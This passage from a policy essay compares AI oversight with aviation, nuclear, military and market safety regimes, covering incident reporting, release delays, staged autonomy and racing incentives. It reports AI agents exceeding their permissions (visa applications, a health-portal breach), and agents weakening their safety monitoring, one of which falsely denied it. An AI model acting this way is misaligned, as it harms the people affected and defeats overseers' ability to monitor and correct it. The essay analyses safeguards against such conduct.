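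Rivals accept limits more easily when everyone has to, as airlines did with TCAS. The White House's accord with the AI industry covers six American companies but not Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president has made clear that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

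Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the danger, because the public bears the costs of unsafe decisions. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also finds it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of fully unconstrained self-improvement. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it gives neither country a reason to slow down.

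### Licences and investigators

AI engineers are not licensed, whereas a pilot who ignores a collision-avoidance advisory can lose their licence. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) describes how nuclear power companies train and accredit their operators, share information about accidents and in some cases answer to self-regulators. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and these meetings might develop into a similar system.

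The federal government has a task force for AI but no independent investigator. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

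Another of the task force's leaders, Emil Michael, will build the system through which companies report problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic may be reluctant to report its failures to him because he negotiated against it for the Department of Defense. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

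Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027 New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These deadlines are much shorter than the roughly three months that passed before Australia's government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. But California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and an increased risk of catastrophe, so it would exclude many breaches of that kind. Neither state has created an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which gathers its own evidence and publishes its findings on the causes of accidents.

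METR comes closest to that role. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, METR believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Unlike an investigator with legal powers, however, METR cannot obtain such material from an unwilling company.

### Ways to buy time

Governments and companies can gain time by delaying a model's release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of June 2026, encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The headline of Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive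 order* (2026) indicates that businesses benefited from the cut. If a power company needs 45 days to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit, 90 days of early access would let it finish before release, but 30 days would leave it exposed for about two weeks afterward.

According to Huxiu, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress in November to impose a different delay, a freeze of 60 to 90 days on breakthrough models during which companies could not use them to develop the next generation. Altman has called for a gradual cap on how intelligent AI systems may become.

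The cost of Amodei's freeze depends on how much faster the new model makes research. If it makes research 20 percent faster than the old model does, a 60-day freeze sets the company back by 10 days:

60 − 60 ÷ 1.2 = 10

If AI makes research five times faster, the same freeze delays research by 48 days. The delay grows as self-improvement gets stronger, which is also when people would most need the time a freeze provides. Congress would find it easier to pass such a rule early, while self-improvement is weak.

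Delays can also apply to single actions. A bank can hold an agent's first payment to a new recipient for an hour, and a company can wait 30 days before permanently erasing any file an agent deletes. Like bombers that can turn back, these delays give people time to change their minds, and they work even if no one understands the model.

### Loosening control by stages in Utah

Utah is gradually giving an AI more authority to prescribe. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

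A doctor is in the loop for the first 100 patients. After that, a mistake can reach a patient before anyone sees it, so the early reviews have to show that mistakes are rare. Suppose that one prescription in 100 is harmful and the doctor recognises every mistake. The chance of finding at least one among the first 100 patients is about 63 percent, and among the first 500 it is over 99 percent. If one in 1,000 is harmful, however, the doctor will probably see none in 500 reviews:

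0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61 percent

That may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be a poor test for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

A company could follow the same pattern with an agent that issues refunds or disconnects suspicious laptops. This requires many similar cases, mistakes that do little harm, and a reviewer who can recognise them. The company would also have to repeat some of the early checks when the model changes. AI research does not meet these conditions well, because decisions about training and release are few and large, and a good record with one model may not carry over to the next.

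### The case for borrowing from older fields

In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre fears a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on opposing sides react to each other too quickly for people to follow, as trading algorithms did in the Flash Crash. He thinks people can stop a mistake from spreading through military systems by providing breaks between automatic steps, as trading halts do in markets.

This approach suits AI agents because a halt does not depend on knowing what went wrong. A company could suspend all its agents whenever they delete more than 1,000 files in a minute, whichever model they run on. Scharre also recognises that the comparison is limited, because war has no equivalent of the authority that can stop everyone in a market. A company can likewise stop all its own agents, but AI programmes in rival countries are more like a war.

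Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people give up too easily on slowing AI development. She says that societies have often passed up valuable technologies, and that even a partial or temporary slowdown can be useful. She also questions whether racing is rational. In a 2023 article for Time, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, who could all get across by walking carefully but might all drown if anyone sprinted.

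A small example shows when she is right. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both hurry, each can expect 50. If only one hurries, it gets everything. Hurrying therefore adds 50 to a company's expected prize whatever the other does. Now suppose that each company that hurries adds r to the probability of a disaster that would cost both companies 1,000. Hurrying pays only if

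50 > 1,000 × r

or if r is below 5 percent. Above that, a company does better to be careful even if its rival is reckless.

One objection to Grace's argument is that companies disagree about r. An executive who considers his own engineers unusually careful will put it well below 5 percent. The argument is also weaker for harm that falls on outsiders. A company whose agent breaks into someone else's network pays for only part of the damage unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the rest. Grace's earlier research also gives a less encouraging example. According to Hatz, she found that the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success when he tried to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb.

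### The case that AI is different

Hatz lists several common objections to nuclear comparisons, which Scharre and others have made. Private companies lead AI research, and software is much harder for inspectors to detect than a missile silo. Supporters of control answer that advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track somewhat as they track uranium. Tracking chips works better for the most advanced models than for older ones that anyone can copy, and it requires rivals to cooperate. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and China could see a chip agreement the same way.

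AI is also general-purpose. TCAS chooses between climbing and descending, while an agent may be able to do almost anything its user can do on a computer. One answer is to limit actions instead of models, as trading limits do. That works for payments and deletions, which are easy to list in advance, but other actions are harder to anticipate. For example, probably no one at Anthropic would have thought to write a rule against submitting visa applications.

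The most serious difference is that an AI agent may mislead the people who supervise it. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases on 20 October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The track circuit at Fort Totten also gave a false reading, but it could not switch off the equipment that might have exposed the error.

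Engineers can build a stop control that the agent cannot override, as the navy did with the firing key on Aegis ships. For example, an agent cannot use a password that the company has cancelled. But someone has to notice a problem before using the control, and a false report prevents this. Supervisors therefore need evidence the agent cannot alter, such as records kept on separate computers, for the same reason that NORAD's officers needed direct links to the sensors.

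Finally, there is no agreed way to measure an AI system's errors. Air traffic controllers know they have failed when two aircraft come closer than the required minimum distance. Games and mathematical proofs have similarly clear tests, Huxiu notes, but scientific ideas and choices between values do not, and an AI trained on a substitute measure may learn to exploit it. Companies can solve this problem for many agents by counting errors such as wrong refunds or needless disconnections. It is much harder to measure whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation they have not tested.

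Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it also shows which policies will not work. Here the comparison shows that the older arrangements fit agents with limited powers fairly well but fit AI research badly, because research produces a model whose faults may appear only after other people, or the next model, depend on it.

### What a law could create

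Legislators could create most of these features at home, but each has a limit:

| Feature | What a law could require | What it could not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | A stop control outside the agent's reach, and backups before deletions | A way to undo a data theft or recall a leaked model |
| Answerable person | An executive who certifies the controls each year | The knowledge to judge an unfamiliar model |
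| Limits on rivals | The same rules for every developer in the country | Compliance abroad |
| Licensed profession | Licences for people who approve risky releases | Agreement on what they need to know |
| Independent investigator | A public body that can demand evidence and publish its findings | An explanation of behaviour that nobody yet understands |
| More time | Waiting periods before companies release or use a model | Time for a person to respond once a fast attack has begun |

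Some of this has started. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, and the accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn their promises into law.

A law could keep models immature only by stopping companies from training better ones. It could instead require evidence before a model gets more authority, as Utah does for acne prescriptions. In AI research, before a company lets the share of changes with human involvement fall, a regulator could require it to show that its reviewers catch planted errors. That test would measure whether the people involved would notice a mistake, which DeepMind's 88 percent figure does not.
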